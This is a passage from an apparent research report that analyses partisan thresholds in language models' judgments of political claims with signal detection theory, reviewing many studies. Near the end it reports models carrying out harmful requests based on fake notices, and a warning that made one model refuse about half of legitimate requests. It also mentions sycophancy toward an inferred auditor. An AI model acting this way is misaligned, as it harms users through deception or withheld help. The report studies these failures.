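In one test, GPT-4o rejected misinformation about a far-right party much more often than misinformation about other parties. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, based the test on 38 policy proposals from a German voting-advice website, where parties had stated their positions before the 2024 European election. They asked about Die Linke (left), the SPD (centre-left), the CDU/CSU (centre-right) and the AfD (far right).

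The main test used loaded questions, which assume something false. One question was whether voters had discovered that the CDU/CSU favoured replacing the euro with a national currency, which the party opposes. A good answer corrects the premise. Human annotators marked each answer as rejecting the premise, going along with it or being too imprecise to tell. GPT-4o rejected the premise in 60.5% of its answers about the AfD, 39.9% about Die Linke, 26.1% about the CDU/CSU and 26.0% about the SPD.

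GPT-4o rejected more false premises about the two parties nearer the extremes than about the two centrist parties, which it treated alike, so the difference isn't simply between left and right. A false premise about the AfD also doesn't necessarily favour the right. If a question wrongly says that the AfD opposes border controls, correcting it describes the party accurately and may even please its supporters.

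GPT-4o was more accurate about some parties' positions than others, which explains much of the difference. For each fact, Lachenmaier and colleagues also asked GPT-4o directly whether the party held the true position and whether it held the opposite one, three times each. Converting their published percentages back into counts shows how often GPT-4o got all six answers right for the facts behind the loaded questions. The table compares this with how often it rejected a false premise in all three of its answers to a loaded question. The last column gives the estimated rejection rate if GPT-4o had been as accurate about every party's positions as it was about the AfD's.

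| Party | All six direct answers correct | All three answers reject premise | Rejection with AfD-level knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die Linke | 49% | 27% | 37% |
| SPD | 31% | 19% | 37% |
| CDU/CSU | 26% | 17% | 34% |
| AfD | 69% | 44% | 44% |

GPT-4o had better knowledge of the AfD's positions than of the CDU/CSU's. With equal knowledge of both, the difference in how often it rejected false premises about the two parties would fall from 27 percentage points to about 11. Lachenmaier and colleagues give more weight to the cases where GPT-4o had little knowledge, because it rejected some false premises about the AfD there too. But those cases seem to include only 24 questions about the AfD, probably based on four proposals, and GPT-4o consistently rejected the premise in six of the questions.

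The remaining 11 points could come from scepticism about claims concerning the AfD, or from false premises that were easier to spot. Distinguishing the two requires answers to loaded questions whose premises are true, which Lachenmaier and colleagues collected but did not analyse. Two hypothetical cases show the difference, counting every answer that doesn't reject the premise as acceptance. If GPT-4o wrongly rejected 20% of true premises about the AfD and 4% of those about the CDU/CSU, d' would be 1.11 for both parties, and the whole difference would be due to threshold. If it wrongly rejected 4% for both parties, d' would be 2.02 for the AfD and 1.11 for the CDU/CSU, so much of the difference would be due to better discrimination.

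The direct questions included true claims, but the paper reports accuracy on them only for all parties combined. GPT-4o confirmed 89.5% of true claims and denied 63.6% of false ones. If every failure to deny a claim counts as acceptance, this gives a d' of 1.60 and a c of −0.45, which indicates a bias toward accepting claims. Mistral 7B had a similar c of −0.51 but a d' of only 0.67, and Llama 3 8B was close to guessing. Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest that the models imitate the human habit of avoiding open disagreement. All three models were released in spring 2024.

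### The slant of unsupported sentences

A model's errors can also lean to one side when it isn't judging claims. In *Directional Hallucinations*, Wang, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) used 21,727 American political news articles published by left, centre and right sources between 2012 and 2022. Llama 3 8B wrote one question about each article. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, DeepSeek 7B and GPT-4o-mini then answered the question using only the article. A detection program marked each sentence in the answers that the article did not support.

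The share of unsupported sentences depended more on the model than on the source.

| Model | Left sources | Right sources |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 22.5% | 20.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.0% | 13.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 15.1% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.9% | 7.8% |

The three small models made slightly more errors with left-leaning articles, while GPT-4o-mini's error rates were practically equal for both sides. If poor knowledge of right-leaning material were causing the errors, the models should have made more of them with right-leaning articles. But a model can answer these questions by reading the article, so the test provides little evidence about its ability to judge a claim from memory.

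A second program then classified the unsupported sentences as left-leaning or right-leaning, and labeled 67.5% of them left-leaning. The share was 63.2% in answers about right-leaning articles and about 70% in answers about left-leaning ones, the latter calculated from the other published rates, so the source of the article made only a small difference.

The classifier had an F1 score of 0.74 on test articles. This score combines how many items of a class a program finds with how often it is right about them. The researchers argue that random mistakes would pull the result towards 50%, so the true slant should be stronger than the measured one. If the program had misread 26% of the sentences on each side, the true left-leaning share would be about 86%. But mistakes may have been more common on one side. A program that recognised 92% of left-leaning sentences and 57% of right-leaning ones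 would also have an F1 of 0.74, and would label 67.5% of an evenly split set as left-leaning. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully rule out such a difference.

The program was trained on whole articles but had to classify single sentences, many of which may have had no political slant, and it had no "neutral" option. Running it on the supported sentences from the same answers would be a useful check. If it also labeled two thirds of those left-leaning, the slant would not be specific to errors.

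Even a perfectly measured slant would not be a threshold gap, because a threshold applies to claims that someone puts to a model, and these models were writing their own sentences. If a model writes 200 left-leaning sentences and 100 right-leaning ones, and 10% of each kind are unsupported, two thirds of its unsupported sentences will lean left only because it wrote more left-leaning sentences. The model may prefer left-leaning subjects or phrasing and still apply the same standard to both sides when it judges claims. Some of the unsupported sentences may also be true, since "unsupported" means only that the article does not back them up.

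The study also measured the models' uncertainty as they wrote, based on how widely probability was spread over possible next tokens. Uncertainty was much higher in unsupported sentences. Among these, the more uncertain sentences were more likely to be labeled left-leaning in DeepSeek and, less strongly, in Llama, but not in Mistral. This suggests that the slant in DeepSeek and Llama appears partly when the model is guessing. If the same happened when models judge claims, a threshold gap would be larger for obscure claims than for familiar ones. An audit could test this by sorting its claims by difficulty.

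### Reward models trained on facts

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested whether training for truthfulness itself produces a political lean. They trained reward models of three sizes on four sets of true and false statements about subjects such as science, well-known people and everyday life. Reward models score text, and developers use the scores to train chatbots. The models in the study learned to score true statements higher than false ones.

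Fulay and colleagues then had these models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning view on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and training set, the models gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The difference usually grew with model size. Three existing reward models, trained on human preferences instead of facts, also favoured left-leaning statements.

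The researchers tested two simple explanations for the political lean. The first was that it came from political material in the training sets. This material made up about 2% of one set and less than 1% of the others, and the lean remained after they removed it. The second was that right-leaning statements merely shared a style with false ones. To test this, they trained a basic model that uses only short sequences of words. It reproduced the lean for only one of the four training sets, the one that other language models had written.

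Another possibility is that left-leaning opinions more often rest on established facts. The results by topic give this explanation limited support. In the models trained on facts, the preference for left-leaning statements was strongest on labour unions and not unusually strong on climate change. On taxes and the death penalty, the models preferred right-leaning statements.

A reward score is similar to a position on the line from "looks false" to "looks true", so uniformly lower scores for right-favourable claims would appear as a threshold gap. The experiment by Fulay and colleagues makes such a gap plausible but cannot show one, because the political statements were opinions with no correct answer. The same reward models could score a balanced set of true and false claims from each side. This would give an AUC for each side and show whether one side's scores were lower overall. The experiment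 used Pythia models with at most 6.9 billion parameters, which are small and old by present standards.

### Fifteen models and PolitiFact's six labels

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* reports the largest test of factual judgment among these studies. It compares the verdicts of 15 models from 2024 and early 2025 with PolitiFact's on more than 6,000 claims. The main score is macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for PolitiFact's six labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Without search or other help, the standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3, while random guessing would score at most about 0.17.

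A model could score this low and still separate true claims from false ones. For example, a model that labelled every "True" claim "Mostly true" and every "Pants on fire" claim "False" would get all of those claims wrong by this measure, even though it separated the true ones from the false ones perfectly. In earlier work that the paper cites, GPT-3 agreed with PolitiFact almost 70% of the time when the labels were reduced to two.

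Reasoning models did little better, with an average gain of 0.06. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but Google's models did worse with search than without it. The models did best when given summaries of PolitiFact articles, with GPT-4o reaching 0.90. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and when the search system returned six summaries, they included the one for the claim being judged 98% of the time. The 0.90 therefore shows mainly that GPT-4o could pick out the relevant verdict and repeat it.

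The paper does not report accuracy by party, but its data are public, so others could calculate it. They would first assign a party to each politician and group the labels into true and false. They could also use the ordered labels to plot an ROC curve for each party, and count the "Not enough information" answers to check whether abstentions obscure a gap between parties.

Comparing answers with and without search would help separate the two explanations. If a model is worse at judging one party's claims because it lacks information, search should narrow the sensitivity gap, though a threshold gap might remain. Answers given with PolitiFact summaries would be less useful, because a model can copy the verdict without applying its own threshold.

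A gap found in such a reanalysis could partly reflect the speakers, because the prompt named each claim's source. Many sources are Facebook posts or viral images with no party. Search could also introduce a lean, since the GPT models mostly cited reliable but left-leaning sites, even when the researchers left PolitiFact out of the count. A site counted as left-leaning if Democrats on Twitter shared it more than Republicans did, which doesn't make its factual reporting wrong.

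*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) used GPT-5.4 mini to score how misleading posts were and checked the model's scores against 2,159 PolitiFact claims. With a cutoff of 0.86, the model correctly classified 92.3% of false or mostly false claims but only 52.2% of true or mostly true ones. Under the definitions used in this report, these rates give a d' of 1.48 and a c of 0.69.

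The researchers chose that cutoff, so this c isn't the model's own threshold. The scores still suggest a bias towards rejecting claims. Claims that PolitiFact had rated "Mostly true" received an average of 0.55, so a cutoff of 0.5 would have rejected many of them. The study did not separate the claims by party, and with only 201 true or mostly true claims, it could not have estimated the gaps between parties precisely.

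### The same text with a different party label

When a study compares two sets of claims, one set may be harder to judge than the other. A few researchers avoid this problem by keeping the text the same and changing only a party label.

*From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) studies how post-training changes whom a model believes when it checks facts. In one analysis, models judged 552 politically neutral claims from people whose profiles said "Proud Democrat", "Proud Republican" or nothing about party. Post-training made Llama 3.1 70B and Tülu 3 70B slightly more inclined to doubt Republicans than Democrats, with effects of 0.021 and 0.064. In OLMo 2 32B, the effect was 0.024 in the opposite direction.

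The claims were identical, so differences in their difficulty or in the model's knowledge of them can't explain these shifts. The shifts look like changes in the threshold for accepting a claim, though confirming that would require separate figures for true and false claims. They relate to the speaker's party rather than the side a claim favours, and their direction varies between models. Three model families were also less likely to reject a claim from a "Proud Democrat" than the same claim with no label. The researchers note that the models may be reacting to personal disclosure rather than to party.

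Models show a similar pattern in content moderation. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) measures how often models wrongly flag harmless text and how that rate changes when a topic label precedes the text.

| Model | Rise in false flags, Democratic label | Rise in false flags, Republican label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.0 points | 0.2 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.4 points | 1.2 points |
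| Llama 3.1 | 0.2 points | 1.1 points |

These results are only changes in the false-alarm rate, so they don't show whether the Republican label made the models more likely to flag text of every kind or worse at telling harmful text from harmless text. Judging whether a post is harmful is also a different task from judging whether a claim is true.

### Newer models and party positions

The most recent models in any of these party comparisons are GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash. In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) tested them in May and June 2026 on questions about where parties stood in the 2025 German and Dutch elections. The standard version of each question came with a passage describing the party's position. In other versions, the researchers removed the passage, made it vague, added a contradictory one or changed it in some other way. Three other language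 models judged whether each answer was faithful to the passage, impartial in tone and suitably certain.

When the passage was clear, the German parties' scores ranged only from 94% to 99%. The differences were larger when the evidence was missing or unclear. Across the altered versions, the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring parties averaged 4.7 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 8.3 for Claude and 11.9 for Qwen. With seven parties and at most 38 statements each, some gap would appear by chance alone.

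The differences between parties did not follow a left-right pattern. Without a passage, Qwen scored 28 points lower for Die Linke than for the other parties, the largest difference. In these cases, it often stated that the information was missing but then answered from memory, most often for Die Linke. Contradictions between two passages hurt performance most on CDU/CSU positions. The models also tended to tone down strong political language, especially the AfD's. GPT-5.4 did this less when labels such as "Party A" replaced party names.

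This test measures how well a model reports what parties want, so it contains no factual claims for the model to accept or reject, and neither d' nor c can be calculated from it. Its "epistemic calibration" score records only whether an answer's tone of certainty suits the evidence, which is not calibration in the usual sense. A model that answers from memory about one party but abstains about another has different thresholds for answering about the two parties, but these are separate from its threshold for accepting a claim as true.

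When Claude and Qwen answered from memory, without a passage, 93% and 79% of their answers, respectively, matched the party's real position. The models almost always said the evidence was missing, but Peters and colleagues count these answers as failures because they rest on the models' own knowledge. An audit of factual claims would count most of them as correct, so the same behaviour could lower a party's score in one test and raise it in the other.

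## Explaining a threshold gap and choosing a remedy

In the invented audit of 800 claims, the model's threshold was −0.22 for left-favourable claims and 0.37 for right-favourable ones. This gap may be justified, because if true claims are rarer on one side, a judge who wants to make as few errors as possible should require stronger evidence before accepting that side's claims. Whether the gap is a fault depends on its cause, and so does the choice of remedy.

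### The threshold with the fewest errors

Let π be the share of claims that are true. Moving the threshold slightly to the right turns a few acceptances into rejections. This helps if most of the affected claims are false and hurts if most are true. The best threshold is therefore the point where true and false claims are equally common:

π · φ(t − T) = (1 − π) · φ(t − F)

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve, which is proportional to e^(−x²/2). Taking logarithms and collecting terms gives:

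(T − F) · [t − ½ (T + F)] = ln((1 − π)/π)

The first factor is d' and the second is c, so the best threshold is:

c = ln((1 − π)/π) / d'

If half the claims are true, the logarithm is zero and the threshold belongs at the midpoint. If only 30% are true, the best c is 0.85 for a judge with a d' of 1 but 0.21 for one with a d' of 4. The share of true claims should affect the threshold less when the judge is better at assessing each claim.

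Inverting the formula shows that a judge with a given d' and c acts as if the share of true claims were 1/(1 + e^(c·d')). In the audit, where d' was 2.12 for left-favourable claims and 2.08 for right-favourable ones, the model acted as if about 61% of left-favourable claims and 32% of right-favourable ones were true.

This reading assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad. If accepting a false claim is k times as bad as rejecting a true one, the best c is ln(k(1 − π)/π)/d'. With half the claims true on each side, the audit's thresholds would be best if k were 2.2 for right-favourable claims and 0.6 for left-favourable ones. Verdicts alone cannot show whether a model's thresholds differ because it implicitly assumes a different share of true claims on each side or because it weights errors differently for each side.

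### The shares in the test and in the world

Half the audit's claims on each side were true, so the best threshold was zero for both. Closing the gap by setting both thresholds to zero would have raised accuracy only slightly, from 85.0% to 85.5% on left-favourable claims and from 83.5% to 85.1% on right-favourable ones. But the model was not told that half the claims were true, and it may have learned a different proportion from its training data.

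Outside the test, the answer depends on which claims are considered. The table gives the formula's results, using the audit's values of d', for two collections from earlier sections: Garrett and Bond's viral statements, and the PolitiFact statements by Democrats and Republicans that Jeoung and colleagues used.

| Claims | True, left | True, right | Best c, left | Best c, right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
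| The audit | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PolitiFact, by speaker's party | 56% | 38% | −0.11 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Viral statements | 74% | 18% | −0.48 | 0.73 | 1.22 |
| Implied by the model's verdicts | 61% | 32% | −0.22 | 0.37 | 0.59 |

The model's gap of 0.59 is too wide for the PolitiFact shares, but only half as wide as it should be for the shares among viral statements.

Neither collection represents all political claims. Fact-checkers choose what to check, and Garrett and Bond picked equal numbers of true and false stories overall. The equal split affects the percentages more than the gap between the thresholds. Picking twice as many true stories would have doubled the odds of truth on both sides, and so lowered both thresholds by nearly the same amount.

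### Four explanations and a test for each

| Possible cause of the gap | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model expects fewer true claims from one side | State the share of true claims on each side | The gap closes when the shares are equal and reverses when they are swapped |
| The model has learned to distrust some sources | Remove the speaker, or change the speaker and keep the claim | The gap shrinks without speakers |
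| Training made one error costlier on one side | State the penalty for each error | The gap closes when the penalties are equal |
| Training created a preference for one side's claims | Compare the base model with its post-trained version | The gap appears after post-training and survives the other tests |

Most of the post-trained models in Laubrock's authorship experiments overreacted to a change in the share of AI texts stated in the prompt, and the size of the reaction depended on the wording. Raising the share from 20% to 80% should have raised the log-odds of answering "AI" by ln 16, or 2.77. For the post-trained Gemma 3 4B, the log-odds moved by 10.65 when the prompt named the AI share first and by 5.61 when it named the human share first. Adding a sentence about the shares changed c by 0.42 on average.

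Before interpreting the gap, a tester therefore has to measure how strongly the model responds to being told what share of claims are true. Telling it that half the claims on each side are true may not be enough, because a model that becomes readier to answer "true" on both sides would keep its gap. Swapping the implied shares between the two sides is more informative. If the tester says that 32% of left-favourable claims and 61% of right-favourable ones are true, a model that uses this information perfectly should show a gap of about 0.57 in the opposite direction.

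In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, all seven commercial models were more inclined to doubt a claim if fact-checkers had rated two of the poster's earlier posts false. Using a poster's record this way is sensible, but it becomes a problem if the model extends its distrust to everyone in a party. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) had language models play left, centre or right voters and read the same posts with either the name of one of three Spanish party leaders or no name. The models rated their support for each post, not its truth. Every name lowered support, by 0.10 each for the centre-left and centre-right leaders and 0.19 for the radical-right leader on a scale from −1 to 1.

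A speaker effect can come from distrust of the speaker or from a mismatch between the speaker and the claim. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) discusses an experiment in which a model's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0% when the prompt attributed it to "a person from China". The model's explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to share the government's position, so it may have been reacting to the mismatch. To tell these apart, a tester can attribute every claim to both a Democrat and a Republican. General distrust of Republicans would raise c for everything they say, while a reaction to mismatches would raise it mainly for their left-favourable claims. A gap that remains when no speaker is named does not entirely rule out learned distrust, since a model may recognise a politician's phrasing.

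A tester can tell a model that it will lose five points for accepting a false claim and one for rejecting a true one. With a d' of 2.1, c should then rise by (ln 5)/2.1, or 0.77. Existing tests instead penalise wrong answers relative to abstaining. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) gives one point for a correct answer, none for abstaining and a stated penalty for an error. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) includes a version with a 100-point penalty, so a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure.

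Many models respond poorly to such rules. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, told 12 versions of small open models to answer only when their probability of being correct exceeded a stated threshold. When the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points, though it should have risen. Adding a line that told the models to reply with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. The models barely used the threshold even when the prompt gave them the probability that their answer was correct. Larger models may do better, since Moon cites a study in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose. If a model ignores penalties in general, the persistence of a political gap under equal penalties is not evidence about the gap's cause.

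*Base and post-trained models.* If the gap already exists in the base model, it probably comes from the training text. If it appears during post-training, the cause could be a preference or treating some errors as worse than others, and comparing the base and post-trained models cannot separate the two. Such effects can differ even between models with the same base. The main experiment in *From Leniency to Suspicion* changed the poster's job, for instance from line cook to accountant, and kept the claim the same. Two of the post-trained models came from different developers but shared a base, Llama 3.1 70B. Tülu 3 became more suspicious of people with lower-status jobs, by less than a percentage point, while Meta's version did not.

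In a third model, OLMo 2 32B, probes could identify the poster's job almost perfectly both before and after post-training. A lower-status job shifted the base model towards "true" but the post-trained model towards "false". The researchers counted a job effect only if it was larger than the changes in how irrelevant details, such as the poster's star sign, affected the model. An audit of political claims needs a similar control. It should also compare c rather than raw log-odds, because Laubrock found that post-trained models gave more extreme log-odds in general.

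A model's assumption about who is asking could also produce a gap, so all four tests need askers from both parties. Introducing the asker as a university researcher auditing AI is not a substitute. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, that introduction changed the share of Democratic-leaning answers by no more than five percentage points in any model.

### Are people's partisan thresholds motivated?

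People's partisan thresholds are hard to interpret in the same way. Partisans may demand more evidence for uncongenial claims because they want them to be false, or because they sincerely expect more of them to be false and judge new ones accordingly.

The formula gives the prior-belief view some unexpected support. In the fourth experiment by Gawronski, Ng and Luke, average c was −0.23 for congenial headlines and 0.57 for uncongenial ones. Because d' was below 0.6, prior expectations should have had a large influence on the threshold. A reader who believed that 53% of congenial headlines and 42% of uncongenial ones were true would minimize expected errors by using those thresholds. Even a mild belief that the other side is less truthful can therefore produce a very partisan pattern of verdicts.

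Such a reader would be reasoning consistently, but their beliefs may be inaccurate. Half the headlines on each side were true, and Democrats and Republicans cannot both be right that the other party's claims are less often true. These beliefs may also come from years of accepting welcome news and looking for flaws in the rest, in which case motivation affects the reader's current judgments through their prior beliefs.

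Evidence for motivation comes from experiments that change people's goals without changing the facts. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He et al., 2026) describes one about an American energy law. Participants who expected to have to justify their party affiliation moved closer to their party's position than a control group did. Prior beliefs can't easily explain this difference, because the researchers assigned participants to the groups. But the instruction may have made people think harder about what their party knew, and the experiment measured support for a policy, not judgments of truth. Asking participants to justify their opinions, which should have encouraged accuracy, had no effect.

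Gawronski, Nahon and Ng write in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions* that people who are more confident that their beliefs are accurate also show more myside bias. Both views predict this, since confident people have stronger expectations and perhaps more to defend. Paying people for correct answers would help to distinguish the views. If the partisan difference shrank, people had been answering partly according to what they wanted to be true or wanted to say. If it didn't, they believed their answers, though motivation might still have shaped those beliefs earlier.

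### Motivated-reasoning experiments with models

Pate and colleagues repeated the energy experiment and three similar ones on ten models, without giving the models a party or any other identity. One of the three concerned politicised science, another oil drilling and immigration, and the third tax cuts and a student bill. Some conditions encouraged loyalty to a party, for example by describing the parties as deeply divided, and others encouraged accuracy. The researchers compared how each model's average answers varied across the conditions with how people's had. Where the original study reported results by party, they compared the models with Democrats, because most models lean left.

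The models did not follow the human pattern. Only three of the 22 correlations between models and people were statistically significant. The highest was .53, for GPT-4o mini in the energy experiment, but that model's correlation was −.26 in the oil and immigration experiment. Asking for reasons, or giving some models demographic profiles, did not make them match people. Many models declined to answer, and only three gave enough answers in all four experiments. Claude 4.5 Haiku did not give enough in any.

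This is evidence against explaining a model's threshold gap by analogy with human partisans, but it doesn't show that models have no directional preference. Telling a model to justify its party affiliation means little if it has no party, and a fixed preference learned in training need not respond to such cues. The experiments also measured opinions about policies, so they could not have detected a threshold gap for factual claims. Pate and colleagues cite other studies in which models with assigned identities showed something like motivated reasoning. An audit that assigns the model a party may therefore create a bias that the model doesn't otherwise have.

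### Evidence or a different threshold

Gawronski and colleagues argue that a remedy should match the reason people accept falsehoods, whether that is low sensitivity, a low overall threshold or myside bias. They recommend checking first whether a remedy reduces belief in false information, and then which of these three causes it changed. A remedy should never lower sensitivity. The same procedure suits language models.

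Poor discrimination calls for better evidence. Web search greatly improved GPT-4o's verdicts on PolitiFact claims, though partly by finding PolitiFact's own articles. Training on correct answers is less dependable. When Dong and colleagues trained four models on labelled questions about when to use a tool, accuracy on new questions of the same kind rose by 17 to 24 points, and the criterion moved close to zero. But the gain in sensitivity did not carry over to other benchmarks. Training on a few thousand fact-checks might likewise teach a model one fact-checker's style without improving its judgment elsewhere.

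The remedy for response bias is a different threshold, which can be much simpler to change. In the same study, shifting only the criterion raised accuracy in models that had been too reluctant to act and usually lowered it in models that had been too willing. In 19 of 20 cases, adding a constant, chosen with 50 labelled examples, to the score of one answer word worked as well as changing the model's internal activity. Adjusting the temperature is a poor substitute because, in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, it changed sensitivity as well as the criterion.

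For the audited model, a developer could raise the score of "true" for right-favourable claims and lower it for left-favourable ones until both thresholds were zero. The model would then reject 15% of true right-favourable claims instead of 25%, but accept 15% of the false ones instead of 8%. With true and false claims in the same proportions as in Garrett and Bond's collection, accuracy would fall from 89% to 85% on right-favourable claims and from 87% to 86% on left-favourable ones. The developer would also need a system that identifies which side each claim favours and deliberately treats the two sides differently.

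A correction chosen on one set of claims may not suit another. Moon applied a threshold outside the model, accepting an answer only if the model's adjusted probability of being correct was high enough. This worked well when Moon based the adjustment on labels from the same questions, but with labels from a different question set, it did worse at a 75% threshold than offering the model "I abstain" as an option.

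### Warnings and credibility ratings

Telling a model to watch out for misinformation is easier than retraining it, but may only make it rate all claims as less credible, including accurate ones. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three models rate the credibility of 250 items based on public agency guidance and 250 items written by other models asked to mislead. They measured discrimination with AUC and response bias with c. The table converts AUC to d' as √2 · z(AUC), because AUC and c are on different scales. Each cell gives the change in d', then the change in c.

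| Message before the items | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short warning | +0.30, +0.09 | +0.16, +0.14 | +0.10, +0.35 |
| Warning with generated examples | −0.30, +0.12 | +0.01, +0.31 | +0.14, +0.38 |
| Unrelated message | −0.32, +0.14 | 0.00, +0.28 | −0.07, +0.37 |

Kanaan and colleagues conclude that most of the messages they tried shifted response bias more than discrimination. In Llama and GPT-OSS, c typically rose by 0.28 to 0.38 while AUC barely changed. An unrelated message raised c about as much, so some of the added scepticism came from having any extra text in the prompt. But the short warning clearly improved discrimination in Gemma and Llama.

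In these figures, a higher c means more doubt about all the items, and a higher d' means better separation of agency guidance from machine-written text. Neither measures the detection of falsehoods, because two people who checked 150 of the generated items classified 114 as true, 28 as unverifiable, 8 as misleading and none as verifiably false.

A second experiment used 196 notices that really were false, such as a fake payment request, and paired each with a legitimate one. Five models rated a notice's credibility, and then a user asked them to act on it. Depending on the model, they carried out 27% to 99% of the harmful requests based on notices they had just rated untrustworthy. With a warning, Gemini 3.6 Flash carried out 7% of harmful requests instead of 29%, but also only 48% of legitimate ones instead of 89%. If carrying out a request counts as acceptance, c rose from −0.34 to 0.76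 and d' fell from 1.78 to 1.43. Gemini became more cautious but no better at distinguishing harmful requests from legitimate ones, even though the warning had improved the models' credibility ratings.

Asking for the rating also reduced the share of harmful requests the models carried out, by 15 percentage points on average. In a test with real scams and false claims, the rating question seems to have improved discrimination. Llama 3.1 8B carried out 92% of harmful requests without it and 78% with it, and 97.5% of legitimate requests in both cases, so d' rose from about 0.5 to 1.2. An audit that asks for a credibility rating before a verdict may therefore make a model seem more careful than it is with ordinary users. None of these results is broken down by political side, so they do not show whether a warning would change a threshold gap.

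### The dispute over inoculation

Psychologists disagree about whether a similar remedy, called "inoculation", works for people. It warns them about manipulation techniques, such as emotional language and conspiracy theories, and shows them weakened examples, often in an online game or a short video. Early studies found that people then recognised more misinformation, but this would also happen if they had simply started calling more stories false, whether or not they were.

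Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* describes a 2023 reanalysis that used signal detection theory to separate discrimination from response bias. The reanalysis found that inoculation made people more sceptical of all news but no better at telling true from false. An independent study with new data reached a similar conclusion in 2024.

*A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and reached the opposite conclusion. Both games and videos improved discrimination between reliable and unreliable news, without making people more sceptical or more credulous overall. The earlier reanalysis covered only eight studies.

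Stafford finds the result persuasive but not decisive, because all 33 experiments come from one extended research group. If the experiments shared a flaw, such as false stories with unrealistically obvious signs of manipulation, pooling them would not remove it. People might have learned to spot those signs without getting better at judging ordinary false news. The independent study therefore deserves more weight than a count of one experiment against 33 would suggest. Until other groups repeat the finding with their own news items, a real improvement in discrimination looks likely for material like that in the experiments but uncertain for other news.

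Gawronski and colleagues also pointed out that the experiments behind the 2023 reanalysis did not vary whether the news suited the participant's politics, so inoculation might have increased myside bias without anyone noticing. A warning could likewise raise a model's rejection rate more for one side's claims than for the other's. Testing the warning on all four groups of claims would show whether it does.

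### Equal error rates or equal calibration

A developer who could set every threshold at will would still have to decide what counts as neutral. One standard is equal error rates, which means the model is as likely to accept a true claim, and as likely to accept a false one, whichever side the claim favours. Another is equal calibration, which means that claims the model gives a 70% probability are true equally often on both sides. Both standards seem fair, but if the share of true claims differs between the sides, no model that makes errors can fully meet both.

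Suppose a model is calibrated on each side. Its average probability must then equal π, the share of that side's claims that are true. Let m₁ be its average probability for true claims and m₀ its average for false ones:

π · m₁ + (1 − π) · m₀ = π, so m₀ = π · (1 − m₁ + m₀)

If the model treats the sides alike, m₁ and m₀ are the same for both. Then m₀ can equal π · (1 − m₁ + m₀) for two different values of π only if 1 − m₁ + m₀ = 0, which means m₀ = 0 and m₁ = 1. The model would have to give every true claim a probability of 100% and every false claim a probability of 0%.

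The same conflict arises with verdicts. In the next example, 70% of left-favourable claims and 30% of right-favourable claims are true, and two models each have a d' of 2 on both sides. One model keeps its threshold at the midpoint. The other gives calibrated probabilities and accepts any claim it rates above 50%.

| Model | Claims | H | FA | Accuracy | True, among claims rated 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
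| Equal error rates | Left-favourable | .84 | .16 | .84 | 70% |
| | Right-favourable | .84 | .16 | .84 | 30% |
| Calibrated | Left-favourable | .92 | .28 | .86 | 50% |
| | Right-favourable | .72 | .08 | .86 | 50% |

The calibrated model is slightly more accurate on both sides, and its probabilities match how often claims are true. But it rejects 28% of true right-favourable claims and only 8% of true left-favourable ones, so true right-favourable claims are penalised because other claims on that side are often false. The model with equal error rates avoids this, but it overestimates how likely right-favourable claims are to be true and underestimates how likely left-favourable ones are. Its "true" verdicts are correct for 93% of left-favourable claims and 69% of right-favourable ones.

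"Neutral" therefore needs a definition before a tester can apply it. Equal error rates may matter more for a model that settles individual disputes, since each claim deserves judgment on its own evidence, while calibration may matter more for one that screens large numbers of posts or supplies probabilities to forecasters. A developer who wants calibration has to specify which population of claims the probabilities apply to.

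Better discrimination makes the choice easier. If d' rose from 2 to 4 in the example, the calibrated model would reject only 4% of true right-favourable claims and 1% of true left-favourable ones. Better evidence can therefore narrow a threshold gap that comes from prior expectations, even if the model discriminates equally well on both sides.
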